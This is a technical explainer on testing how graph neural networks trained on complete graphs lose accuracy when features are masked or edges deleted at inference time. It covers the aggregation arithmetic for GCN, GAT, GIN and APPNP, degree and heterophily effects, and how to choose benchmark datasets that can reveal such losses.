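# Testing graph neural networks with masked features and deleted edges after training

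## Graph neural networks and inputs that go missing after training

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. The model's prediction for a node depends partly on that node's features and partly on those of nearby nodes. Researchers have applied GNNs to citation networks, molecules, loan fraud, job recommendation and air pollution. The predictions depend on both features and edges, and either may be incomplete when the trained model is used, for example because a sensor has stopped reporting or a radio link has dropped out. Testing how much accuracy the model then loses without retraining requires an exact definition of what goes missing and when.

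### Attributed graphs and node classification

For a graph with $n$ nodes and $d$ features per node, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. The vector $Y$ holds one class label per node. $A$, $X$ and $Y$ together make up an attributed graph. In node classification, the model receives $A$, $X$ and the labels of some nodes, and predicts the labels of the others.

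One example is AIR, a sensor network used in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026). It has 430 nodes, each with seven environmental measurements as features, and the label to predict is a category of sensor status. $X$ therefore has 430 rows and seven columns, and a failed reading leaves one cell empty. According to *Tackling Incomplete Data in Air Quality Prediction* (2025), such missing values come from broken sensors, maintenance and unstable data transmission, and they may be scattered at random or follow a pattern.

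Links can fail too. In *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations*, Gao, Isufi and Ribeiro (2021) consider wireless sensor networks, where the edges are radio connections that break at random when the signal fades. A broken link changes two cells of $A$ from 1 to 0, one for each direction. Deleting an edge requires no further decision because a zero in $A$ already means "no edge", but the network cannot compute with an empty cell in $X$, so somebody has to choose a placeholder.

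### Message passing and five architectures

Nearly all current GNNs work by message passing. Each node $v$ starts with its own features as its representation, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. Every layer then updates that representation in two steps, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

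where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The layer first condenses the neighbours' representations into one vector and then merges that vector with what the node already had. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, had earlier given a closely related form, in which a learned function computes a message along each edge and the node adds the messages up. They showed that at least eight published models fit it. One layer reaches only the direct neighbours, so, as *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) explains, models repeat the step. After $K$ layers a prediction can depend on any node up to $K$ edges away, and the last representation yields the class.

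Architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate, and five recur in work on missing inputs. Below, $W$ is a matrix of trained weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, takes a normalised average over the node and its neighbours, with $\tilde d_v$ the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one:

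$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\Big)$$

- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, averages over a random sample $S(v)$ of the neighbours, of fixed size, and joins the result end to end with the node's own representation (they also tried other aggregators than the mean):

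$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)}\big[h_v^{(k-1)} \,;\, \text{mean}_{u \in S(v)}\, h_u^{(k-1)}\big]\Big)$$

- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted sum. It computes each weight $\alpha_{vu}$ from the representations at both ends of the edge and scales the weights around a node to add up to one:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

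- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed to tell apart as many neighbourhoods as possible, uses a plain sum and passes it through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network; $\epsilon$ is a trained or fixed number:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

- APPNP, from Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, first predicts from each node's own features alone, $H = f_\theta(X)$, and then spreads these predictions over the graph, returning at every step with probability $\alpha$ to the node's own prediction:

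$$Z^{(0)} = H, \qquad Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat A Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

The matrix $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$ in the last formula applies the GCN's normalised average to all nodes at once. Here $I$ adds a self-loop to each node, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\tilde d_v$. The scalar $\alpha$ in APPNP is unrelated to GAT's attention weights.

None of these formulas contains a weight that belongs to a particular node or edge, so the same trained weights will run on any $A$, and on any $X$ with the right number of columns. Klicpera and colleagues took networks trained without any graph, added the propagation step only at prediction time, and found that accuracy rose. Deleting edges after training also changes the graph used for prediction, but it removes connections instead of adding them.

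### The inference-time test

Inference is the stage at which a finished model makes predictions. An inference-time test begins with ordinary training on the clean graph, the graph before anyone has masked or deleted anything. This gives a set of weights $\theta^*$. The tester freezes them, alters $A$ or $X$, runs the frozen model again and scores both sets of predictions against the same true labels:

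$$\text{Drop} = P\big(f_{\theta^*}(A, X),\, Y\big) - P\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X'),\, Y\big)$$

Here $P$ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy on the test nodes, and $A'$ and $X'$ are the altered inputs. In feature masking, a matrix $M$ of zeros and ones marks the hidden values and a matrix $C$ supplies the placeholders, so that $X' = (1-M)\odot X + M \odot C$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. In edge deletion, a matrix $B$ marks the deleted edges and $A' = (1-B)\odot A$. The nodes and labels do not change. The perturbation rate is the share of feature values, or of edges, that the tester removes. If these are chosen at random, the drop in performance varies between draws, and a single draw only estimates the average drop.

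Gao and colleagues describe the same arrangement for their sensor networks, with training on the nominal graph and deployment on randomly damaged ones. Their $p$ is the probability that an edge survives, whereas Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, use $p$ for the probability of deletion. Gao and colleagues also draw a new set of broken links for every exchange of messages, so a link may fail in one step and work in the next. Deleting edges once and using the damaged graph in every layer models a lasting failure instead.

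Several neighbouring procedures look much like this test and answer other questions.

Testing a model on inputs that go missing only after training is most easily confused with training it on damaged data. *Stochastic Graph Neural Networks* (2020) trains its model with random link losses, so the weights can adjust to them. Ferrini and colleagues also train with missing features. In one of their regimes, features go missing by the same rule and at the same rate in training and test. In another, half the feature values are missing in training, under a rule that depends on the values or the labels, and then 0, 25 or 50 percent are missing at random in the test. Their scores measure how well a model handles missing features after training on data with the same or a different pattern of gaps. They don't show how much performance a model trained on complete data would lose, which is what an operator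 needs to know when sensors begin to fail after deployment.

Dropout also removes things at random, but only during training. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN with dropout, which sets a random part of the values inside the network to zero at each training step. This discourages the model from relying too heavily on any of them. Some training methods similarly delete random edges. Any of these methods may make the finished model more or less sensitive to missing inputs, but a dropout rate of 0.5 in training does not show how well the model performs with half the features missing. GraphSAGE differs because it also samples neighbours during prediction. When a node has more neighbours than the sample holds, the model leaves some out even on the clean graph, so its clean score can vary a little between runs.

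Masking and deletion remove information from the input, whereas noise and false edges add wrong information. If a sensor reports 40 degrees instead of 14, the model still receives a number, and nothing in the input marks it as false. The field's terminology blurs this distinction. Guo and colleagues, for example, use "feature noise" for adding random values to the features and "structure noise" for removing edges at random. Only structure noise tests missing inputs at inference time in the sense used here.

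### Transductive and inductive tests, chance and attack, homophily

In a transductive test, the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, and only their labels are hidden. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, Veličković and colleagues trained with the labels of 140 papers but the feature vectors of all of them. In an inductive test, the nodes are new. On a dataset of protein interactions, they trained on 20 graphs and tested on two that were not used in training. A transductive model has therefore been trained on the intact features and edges that the tester later removes, while an inductive model must handle new nodes and missing inputs together. The same architecture can be tested either way. Kipf and Welling introduced the GCN for transductive use, and *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), a survey, notes that it also works inductively, though what it has learned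 may depend strongly on the training graph.

A perturbation is random when chance, or a rule that ignores the model, determines what goes missing. It is adversarial when someone chooses the removals to do the most harm, for instance to make the model misclassify a particular node. Random removal estimates the performance drop to expect from ordinary failures, while adversarial removal tests the worst case, so a small drop under random removal does not mean the drop will be small under adversarial removal.

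Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label. It is often measured as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Kipf and Welling point out that earlier methods assumed homophily when they penalised a model for giving linked nodes different predictions, although an edge need not mean similarity. Where homophily is low (heterophily), a node's neighbours mostly belong to other classes, and losing an edge may have quite a different effect.

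### Missing features and links in practice

Benchmarks for graph models usually come with complete features. In *GAD in the Wild*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize this in the detection of anomalies such as fraud, where missing data are common in practice. One of the best-documented cases in that field is the graph published in *DGraph* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which comes from Finvolution, a Chinese consumer-lending company. Its nodes are 3.7 million users, and an edge records that one user named another as an emergency contact. Each user has 17 features taken from a personal profile with optional fields, and 49.9 percent of all the values are missing.

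Most users lack either none of the values or 14 of them, so a profile tends to be either full or nearly empty. Missing values also correlate with the label, since 41.8 percent of normal borrowers have none, compared with 19.0 percent of fraudsters. A test that blanks out single cells at random would reproduce neither pattern. Links are also missing, because Huang and colleagues left out contacts who were not Finvolution users. An absent edge in this graph may mean that a person named nobody or named somebody outside the company's records.

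In air-quality monitoring, inputs go missing for physical reasons. *AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of hourly pollution readings from 2021 to 2025. It includes only stations that had valid readings more than half the time for at least one of six pollutants, a lenient rule that only about 35 percent of the candidate stations passed. Of the 3,720 that remained, 3,412 actively measured fine particles but only 1,456 measured carbon monoxide. The task is forecasting rather than classification, and only readings go missing, not the edges, which join each station to its nearest neighbours on the globe. The benchmark keeps the gaps in the readings, whereas many earlier datasets filled them in by interpolation.

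*LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a GNN deployed at LinkedIn on a graph of up to a hundred billion nodes, most of which have few interactions. Engineers compensate by adding artificial edges from poorly connected nodes to similar, well-connected ones. Most of the missing links never existed, so this is evidence of sparse neighbourhoods in a deployed system, not of edges being deleted after training.

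The lending and air-quality data also have gaps in the training period. They show that inputs go missing on a large scale and in patterns, but a model trained on them never has a complete graph to begin with. To measure how much performance a frozen model loses when inputs go missing, a tester has to start with reasonably complete data and deliberately remove parts of it.

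## How a deleted edge or a masked feature changes a prediction

In a small example, a node has four neighbours, each with a single number as its feature: 1, 1, 1 and −1. Positive numbers are typical of class A and negative numbers of class B. The neighbours' features have a sum of 2 and a mean of 0.5, so sum and mean aggregation both favour class A. We can work out by hand what a frozen model receives after a deletion or a masking, and so predict the effect. Trained networks have many features and several layers, and only tests on such networks can show how far these predictions hold.

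### One neighbour out of four

Deleting the edge to one of the neighbours with value 1 lowers the sum to 1 and the mean to 1/3. Keeping the edge and replacing that neighbour's feature with zero also lowers the sum to 1, but the mean is 1/4 because the neighbour still counts in the division.

*Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines zero as a neutral value of an aggregation function if including an extra zero among its inputs never changes the result. Zero is neutral for a sum but not for a mean. Deleting an edge to a neighbour therefore has the same effect as setting all of that neighbour's features to zero in the first layer of a model that sums, but a different effect in one that averages.

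According to Xu and colleagues, a sum preserves the whole collection of neighbours' values, whereas a mean preserves only their proportions. Eight neighbours, six with value 1 and two with −1, have the same mean as the original four but twice the sum. Deleting three of the six and one of the two would halve the sum and leave the mean at 0.5.

Removing some inputs strengthens the evidence for class A. Deleting the edge to the neighbour whose value is −1 raises the sum to 3 and the mean to 1. Masking that neighbour's feature to zero also raises the sum to 3, but the mean rises only to 3/4 because it still includes the neighbour.

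### Half the neighbours at random

Deleting each edge independently with probability 0.5 gives 16 equally likely outcomes. The expected sum falls from 2 to 1. The remaining neighbours are a random sample of the original four, so the expected mean stays at 0.5 across the 15 outcomes where at least one neighbour remains. Masking features with zero at the same rate halves both the expected sum and the expected mean.

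The prediction can change even if the expected mean does not, because a single draw can produce a mean of −1, 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. Whether a smaller value matters depends on what the model does with it next. If the model predicts class A for any positive value, only the sign matters. The sum and the mean always have the same sign, and both deletion and masking leave it positive in 11 of the 16 outcomes. Multiplying every class score by the same positive number does not change which score is highest, so a network without bias terms, whose only nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, would keep all its predictions if all its inputs shrank by the same factor.

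A bias term, a constant that a layer adds, removes this protection. Suppose training on the clean graph sets the boundary for class A at a mean of 0.3. After one deletion, the mean is 1/3 and the prediction stays the same, but after one masking, the mean is 1/4 and the prediction flips. The equivalent boundary for a model that sums is 1.2.

| At a removal rate of 0.5 | Edge deletion | Masking with zero |
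|---|---|---|
| Expected sum (clean: 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected mean (clean: 0.5) | 0.5 if any neighbour survives | 0.25 |
| Still class A, sum with boundary 1.2 | 5 of 16 outcomes | 5 of 16 outcomes |
| Still class A, mean with boundary 0.3 | 11 of 16 outcomes | 5 of 16 outcomes |

Nonlinear functions that flatten large values, such as the sigmoid, also make scale matter, because they shrink some differences more than others.

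By the arithmetic, deleting edges should harm models that sum over neighbors, such as GIN, more than models that average, and replacing features with zeros should harm both. Experiments support only part of this. *Graph Hopfield Networks* (Rao, Wa and Athavale, 2026) attributes GIN's large losses under edge deletion to its sum, but its GIN held up well under feature masking.

### Why nodes with few neighbours suffer first

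If a tester deletes each edge independently with probability $p$, a node with $d$ neighbours loses all of them with probability $p^d$. At $p = 0.5$, this probability is 1/2 for a node with one neighbour and less than 1/1,000 for a node with ten. Adding up $p^d$ over all nodes gives the expected number that end up isolated. If the tester instead deletes an exact share of the edges, the formula is approximate, but the difference is small in a large graph.

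Poorly connected nodes also lose more of their neighbours' influence short of isolation. Many models include the node itself in the average through a self-loop, which deletion leaves in place. If $K$ neighbours survive, the node's own feature has weight $1/(K+1)$. Averaging this over all possible values of $K$ gives the formula derived by Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-squashing in Graph Neural Networks*:

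$$\text{expected own weight} = \frac{1-p^{\,d+1}}{(1-p)(d+1)}$$

In the four-neighbour example, the node's own weight rises from 0.20 to 0.39 at $p = 0.5$. The remaining weight divides equally among the neighbours, so each neighbour's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

| Neighbours | Chance of losing all | Neighbours' total weight, clean | Expected total at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
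| 2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Singh and colleagues derived the formula to study edge dropping during training, but they did not account for how dropping edges changes the learned weights. The formula therefore applies at least as well to a model whose weights are frozen.

An average over fewer neighbours is also noisier. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) show that the probability of misclassifying a node is at most $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the squared expected margin between the right class and a rival, divided by the variance of that margin. For a simplified one-layer model that averages neighbours, their lower bound on $R$ is inversely proportional to $1 + 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours. Cutting four neighbours to two raises $1 + 1/d$ from 1.25 to 1.5,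 while cutting 40 to 20 raises it only from 1.025 to 1.05. The variance in their theorem comes from random features, not from deleted edges, so applying it to deletion is an extrapolation. They also find that the number of neighbours is not the only cause, since better-connected nodes may differ in how similar and how diverse their neighbours are. With GCN's normalisation, the representations of poorly connected nodes often varied less than those of well-connected nodes.

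Accuracy on clean graphs is mostly higher for nodes with more neighbours, as expected. In *Aggregation Buffer*, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy on the third of test nodes with the most neighbours and the third with the fewest. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, their GCN classified 80.8 percent of the first group correctly and 62.8 percent of the second. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, the order reversed, with 35.1 percent correct in the first group and 45.9 percent in the second. Where extra neighbours do not help a node on the clean graph, there is less reason to expect that losing some will hurt it.

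### How GCN, GAT and APPNP adjust

GCN only partly compensates for a lost neighbour. Suppose a node and its four neighbours each have four edges, so that $\tilde d = 5$ for each and every weight is 1/5. Deleting one of the node's edges lowers $\tilde d_v$ to 4. The weight of each surviving neighbour rises to $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 5} \approx 0.224$, whereas a plain average would raise it to 0.25. GCN compensates fully only if the neighbours lose edges too. When every node goes from four neighbours to two, all the weights rise from 1/5 to 1/3 and again add up to one. GCN should therefore behave much like an average when deletions are spread evenly over the graph, and less so when they are concentrated on a few nodes. Masking a feature does not change these weights.

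When an edge is deleted in GAT, the softmax (the step that scales the attention weights to add up to one) redistributes all of the deleted neighbour's weight among the remaining neighbours. For example, ignoring the self-loop, a node might have three neighbours with value 1 and weight 0.3 each, and a fourth with value −1 and weight 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.8. Deleting a neighbour with value 1 divides the remaining weights by 0.7, and the sum becomes 0.71. The change is small because the weights were nearly even. If the deleted neighbour had held a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the prediction would now depend entirely on neighbours that previously had little weight. Masking a neighbour's features changes its weight, because GAT computes the weights from the features. The new weight may be larger or smaller than the old one, and the neighbour still takes up that share of the total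 while adding nothing to the sum.

When a node has no edges left, its self-loop receives the full weight of 1. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network then transforms each node's own features much as an MLP would. The models in that study were trained on the damaged graphs, and their accuracy there matched an MLP's. A frozen GAT may be more or less accurate than an MLP, since it learned its weights from mixtures of neighbours.

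APPNP has a more definite fallback, the node's own prediction $H$, which doesn't depend on any edges. For an isolated node, the propagation matrix contains only the self-loop, with weight 1, so each step gives $(1-\alpha)H + \alpha H = H$. Deleting edges can therefore remove the neighbours' contribution but cannot change $H$. It is unclear how good $H$ is on its own, because Klicpera and colleagues trained the network that produces it together with the propagation, not to classify alone. Masking features, however, damages $H$ itself, and APPNP mixes the damaged $H$ back in at every step. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, APPNP lost little under deletion and a great deal under masking.

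### A second layer

Information from a node two edges away must cross both edges. If each survives with probability $1-p$, the path survives with probability $(1-p)^2$, or 1/4 at $p = 0.5$. Alternative routes help. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, who delete edges and mask whole nodes at inference, give the probability that a message from node $w$ still arrives as

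$$\Big[1 - \prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p)^{|q|}\big)\Big](1-p_a)$$

where $q$ runs over the paths from $w$, $|q|$ is the number of edges on a path and $p_a$ is the probability that $w$'s features are masked. The formula is exact for up to two layers. With two separate two-edge paths and no masking, the probability at $p = 0.5$ rises from 1/4 to 7/16.

Path length affects only the first factor, so the effect of deleting edges compounds with distance, unlike the effect of masking features. Suppose each of the four neighbours has four further neighbours with values 1, 1, 1 and −1. A model that adds up these values gets a total of 8 from the nodes two edges away. Deleting half the edges cuts the expected total to 2, while masking half the nodes cuts it to 4. Lee and colleagues prove a related result for GCN, showing that a changed graph can add a new error at every layer, on top of the error from the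 layer before.

Masking and deletion also stop being equivalent under sum aggregation once there is a second layer. A neighbour with masked features collects information from its own neighbours in the first layer and passes it on in the second, while a deleted edge carries nothing in either layer. This may partly explain why GIN was more robust to masking than to deletion.

With more layers, random edge deletion shifts influence further towards nearby nodes. Singh and colleagues prove that in a simplified GCN with $L$ layers, it always lowers the expected influence of nodes exactly $L$ edges away. The expected influence of closer nodes may rise or fall. When they calculated it for six layers on 100 molecular graphs, a node's own influence and that of its direct neighbours rose, while that of more distant nodes fell. They assume a new random deletion in each layer, so the exact figures do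 not apply to a graph that loses its edges once.

### When deletion improves accuracy

Suppose the model adds the node's own feature, −1.5, to the sum over its neighbours, as GIN does with $\epsilon = 0$. The total on the clean graph is 0.5, so the model predicts class A. Deleting the edge to one of the neighbours with value 1 lowers the total to −0.5, and the prediction changes to class B. This change doesn't require a bias term, because deletion reduces only the neighbours' part of the total.

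Whether the change is an error depends on the true class. If the true class is A, deleting half the edges at random lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 1 to 5/16. If it is B, three of the four neighbours were misleading, and the same deletion raises the chance from 0 to 11/16. Accuracy over a whole graph can therefore rise if enough nodes have mostly misleading neighbours, which is more likely under heterophily.

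Random deletion removes the same proportion of helpful and misleading neighbours on average, so it does not make neighbourhoods more reliable on average. Any systematic gain must come from the node's own features having more relative weight. By contrast, *Revisiting the role of heterophily in graph representation learning* (2022) reports large improvements in standard GNNs when all edges between nodes of different classes are deleted, but choosing those edges requires knowing the labels.

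Deleting edges may improve predictions for nodes with a small share of neighbours in their own class. Lee and colleagues looked separately at the third of nodes where this share was smallest. On the citation network PubMed, an MLP, which uses no edges, classified 73.2 percent of these nodes correctly, compared with 67.3 percent for a GCN. On Actor, a heterophilous graph, the MLP reached 31.7 percent and the GCN 19.1 percent. On Squirrel, however, the GCN did better, with 42.2 percent against 32.6. Heterophily alone does not make edges harmful, because if nodes of class B reliably have neighbours of class A, a model can learn to treat class A neighbours as a sign of class B. Deleting those edges then removes useful information. The comparison is also indirect, since the MLP was trained separately and is a different model from a frozen GCN without edges.

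Singh and colleagues dropped edges during training and restored the full graph for the test. They found that accuracy on three heterophilous graphs fell as they dropped more edges, but this result doesn't show whether deleting edges after training can improve accuracy.

### When redundant neighbours hide a loss

On a homophilous graph, neighbours often carry the same information. If all four neighbours have value 1, the mean stays 1 as long as one of them remains. For a node with ten such neighbours, the chance of losing them all is 0.1 percent when half the edges are deleted, 11 percent at a rate of 0.8 and 35 percent at 0.9. Accuracy should therefore stay nearly flat over most deletion rates and fall only at high ones. Each deletion still leaves the node dependent on fewer neighbours, but accuracy doesn't reflect this while the predicted class stays the same. This redundancy may explain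 why GAT lost only 1.5 percentage points on average when Guo and colleagues deleted half the edges in four datasets.

Coşkun and colleagues built an extreme case, using artificial graphs made of two clusters of 16 nodes, with an edge between every pair of nodes in the same cluster. Accuracy held steady until they had removed more than about 30 percent of the edges at random. They suggest this was because most nodes could still reach each other within the network's three layers. Removing every edge from two nodes deletes a smaller share of the edges, but it lowered their GCN's accuracy below that of an MLP.

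They also tested GNNs that classify cancers using a network of known gene interactions. Removing every edge barely changed the accuracy. Logistic regression, which uses no graph, did better than the GNNs, so the accuracy probably held because the models had gained little from the edges in the first place, not because the edges were redundant.

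## Choosing datasets that can reveal a loss of robustness

A model can look robust because the labels can be predicted without whatever the tester removed, as with the gene network in the cancer tests of Coşkun and colleagues. A flat curve on such data reflects the dataset more than the model. This can happen with features as well as edges, so it helps to find out how much the task depends on each before testing a frozen model.

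### Sparse word lists and dense measurements

Feature sparsity is the share of zeros in the feature matrix:

$$s(X)=\frac{\text{number of cells of } X \text{ equal to } 0}{n\,d}$$

Most tests of missing features use the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, whose features record which words from a vocabulary occur in each paper. Each paper contains few of these words, so nearly all the values are zero. Ferrini and colleagues compared these networks with four graphs that have few zeros or none. AIR is the sensor network described earlier. ELECTRIC is a model of the Texas power grid, with transmission lines as edges and quantities such as voltage angle as features. In TADPOLE, the nodes are 555 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, each with 15 clinical and imaging measurements, none of them zero. The fourth graph is synthetic. A fixed two-layer GCN computed its labels from five random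 numbers per node, so a GNN can predict them almost perfectly when nothing is missing.

The table gives F1 scores for a standard GNN that receives zeros in place of missing values, with every value equally likely to be missing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds.

| Dataset | Features per node | Feature sparsity | F1, none missing | 10% missing | 50% missing | 80% missing |
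|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 0.987 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 0.992 | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.701 |
| PubMed | 500 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.851 | 0.820 |
| AIR | 7 | 0.162 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.832 | 0.709 |
| ELECTRIC | 5 | 0.200 | 0.912 | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.465 |
| Synthetic | 5 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.902 | 0.732 | 0.610 |

Ferrini and colleagues conclude that scores on the citation networks fall only when about 85 to 90 percent of the values are missing, however those values are chosen, but their tables contain exceptions. When some nodes lost all their features and others none, the same model's score fell from 0.726 to 0.617 on CiteSeer with 70 percent of the values missing. When the gaps fell mainly on the most informative words, the score of GOODIE, a method that also spreads known labels along the edges, fell from 0.784 to 0.509 on PubMed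 with 50 percent missing. The citation networks therefore show little of the damage from uniform masking, but they can reveal damage from some other kinds.

TADPOLE is an exception in the other group. Its features contain no zeros, yet most models lost less performance on it at low masking rates than on the other three graphs. Its edges may explain this. The original data had no graph, so Ferrini and colleagues linked patients whose most informative measurements were similar, and these edges preserve some of the information that masking removes from the features.

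These curves come from models trained with the same kind and share of gaps as in the test, not from frozen models. A flat curve means enough information remained for a model that had adjusted to the gaps, and a frozen model may well lose accuracy at a smaller share of gaps. A steep curve is more useful for choosing a dataset, because if even retrained models lose accuracy, the features matter to the task.

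### What the information bound allows

To explain the flat curves, Ferrini and colleagues prove a bound on the information that masking can destroy. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the labels. Let $\tilde X$ be the feature matrix with a question mark in every masked cell, and let $\Delta = I(Y;\tilde X) - I(Y;X)$. If all features are 0 or 1 and each value goes missing independently with probability $\mu$, then

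$$-\,n\,d\,\mu\,h_2\big(\mathbb{E}[s(X)]\big)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;0, \qquad h_2(u) = -u\log_2 u-(1-u)\log_2(1-u)$$

The upper limit means that such masking cannot add information about the labels. For the lower limit, the proof replaces the information lost about the labels with all the information lost about the features, which is at least as large. Each cell is hidden with probability $\mu$, and a hidden cell that equals 1 with probability $\pi$ adds $h_2(\pi)$ bits to that loss, while a visible cell adds none. Adding up the cells and replacing each cell's $\pi$ with the average gives the formula.

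Cora's sparsity of 0.987 makes $h_2$ about 0.098 bits per cell, or 141 bits for the 1,433 features of one paper. Masking half the values could destroy up to 70 bits per node. A label with seven classes carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, so under this bound masking could destroy everything the features reveal about the labels. The bound rules this out only at masking rates below about 2 percent. A dataset with five evenly split yes-or-no features could lose at most 2.5 bits per node at 50 percent masking. By this measure Cora could lose far more than a small dense dataset, but the experiments showed the opposite.

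The paper describes the bound as "loose in general" and lists conditions under which it is tight, one of which is that different feature matrices always produce different labels. Cora cannot meet this condition, because its papers have many different word lists but only seven labels. In a note on the paper, Ferrini nonetheless calls the bound tight and infers that no method can lose much information until masking becomes extreme. The paper's experiments support the case against sparse benchmarks much better than the theorem does. The abstract of an earlier version, *Beyond Sparse Benchmarks* (2025), claims only that performance on such datasets declines slowly.

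Masking removes the same share of a paper's words on average, however sparse its features are. An average Cora paper has about 18 words, recorded as ones in its features, and masking half the values hides about nine of them. Redundancy probably explains the model's robustness better than sparsity does, because a few of the remaining words, or the words of neighbouring papers, may be enough to identify the topic. A paper with 18 words has a 2 percent chance of losing all of them at a masking rate of 80 percent, 15 percent at 90 and 83 percent at 99. The F1 score of the model in the table fell only from 0.835 at a rate of 80 percent to 0.826 at 90, and then to 0.655 at 99.

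A large number of features does not by itself create redundancy. Ferrini and colleagues again found a steady decline on synthetic graphs with 20 and 50 features per node, and on one with 50,000 nodes. Sparsity also depends on how the data is encoded. Subtracting each column's mean would remove nearly all of Cora's zeros without losing any information.

### Learned embeddings

Dense features can be redundant too. In many large graph datasets, each node's features are an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computed from text or other raw data. To test what happens when such numbers go missing, Ferrini and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to turn AIR's seven measurements into 256 numbers. They then trained GNNs on the original measurements and on the 256 numbers, with uniform masking in both cases.

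With nothing missing, F1 was between 0.92 and 0.93 on both the raw measurements and the embeddings. On the raw measurements, it fell to 0.899 with 10 percent of the values missing and 0.859 with 20 percent missing. On the embeddings, it was 0.905 with half the values missing and still 0.896 with 70 percent missing. The embeddings held the same information as the measurements, but the autoencoder had spread it over many more columns.

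Masking single embedding values is also unrealistic. A sensor can fail to report a temperature, but an algorithm that computes 256 numbers does not normally leave out 30 of them. If a paper's text is missing, its whole embedding is missing, so masking the entire embeddings of some nodes is a more sensible test.

Ferrini and colleagues examined 11 datasets from three benchmark collections and rejected all of them for tests of missing features, because the features were embeddings, had too many zeros or did not exist. This may be too strict. One rejected dataset, tolokers-2, has 16 features, some categorical and some numerical, and half its feature values are zero. But a zero in a category code still records an answer, which a person might not give.

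### Testing the dataset itself

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general check called RINGS, which replaces either the features or the edges of a dataset and leaves the other intact.

| Version | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | All zeros | None |
| Complete | A code unique to each node | One between every pair of nodes |
| Random | Random values | Placed at random |

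The first measure, performance separability, compares how well models do on the different versions. The tester tunes and trains a model separately on each version, repeats the training from many random starts, and compares the distributions of scores. Coupette and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have identical distributions and 1 if their ranges do not overlap. If models do no better with the real edges than with none, there is no evidence that the edges add anything to the features for that task.

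They applied this to 13 datasets in which each whole graph has a label, tuning 273 GAT, GCN and GIN models. If both the features and the edges matter, models should do better on the original dataset than on any altered version, but this happened in only three datasets. On Enzymes, a set of protein graphs, models did best with no edges. On DD, another set of protein graphs, random edges worked better than the real ones. We therefore learn little about a model if deleting edges from Enzymes doesn't hurt its performance.

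The second measure, mode complementarity, requires neither training nor labels. It compares the distances between nodes in the graph, $D_S$, with the distances between their features, $D_F$, after dividing each set of distances by its largest value:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\big|D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j)\big|$$

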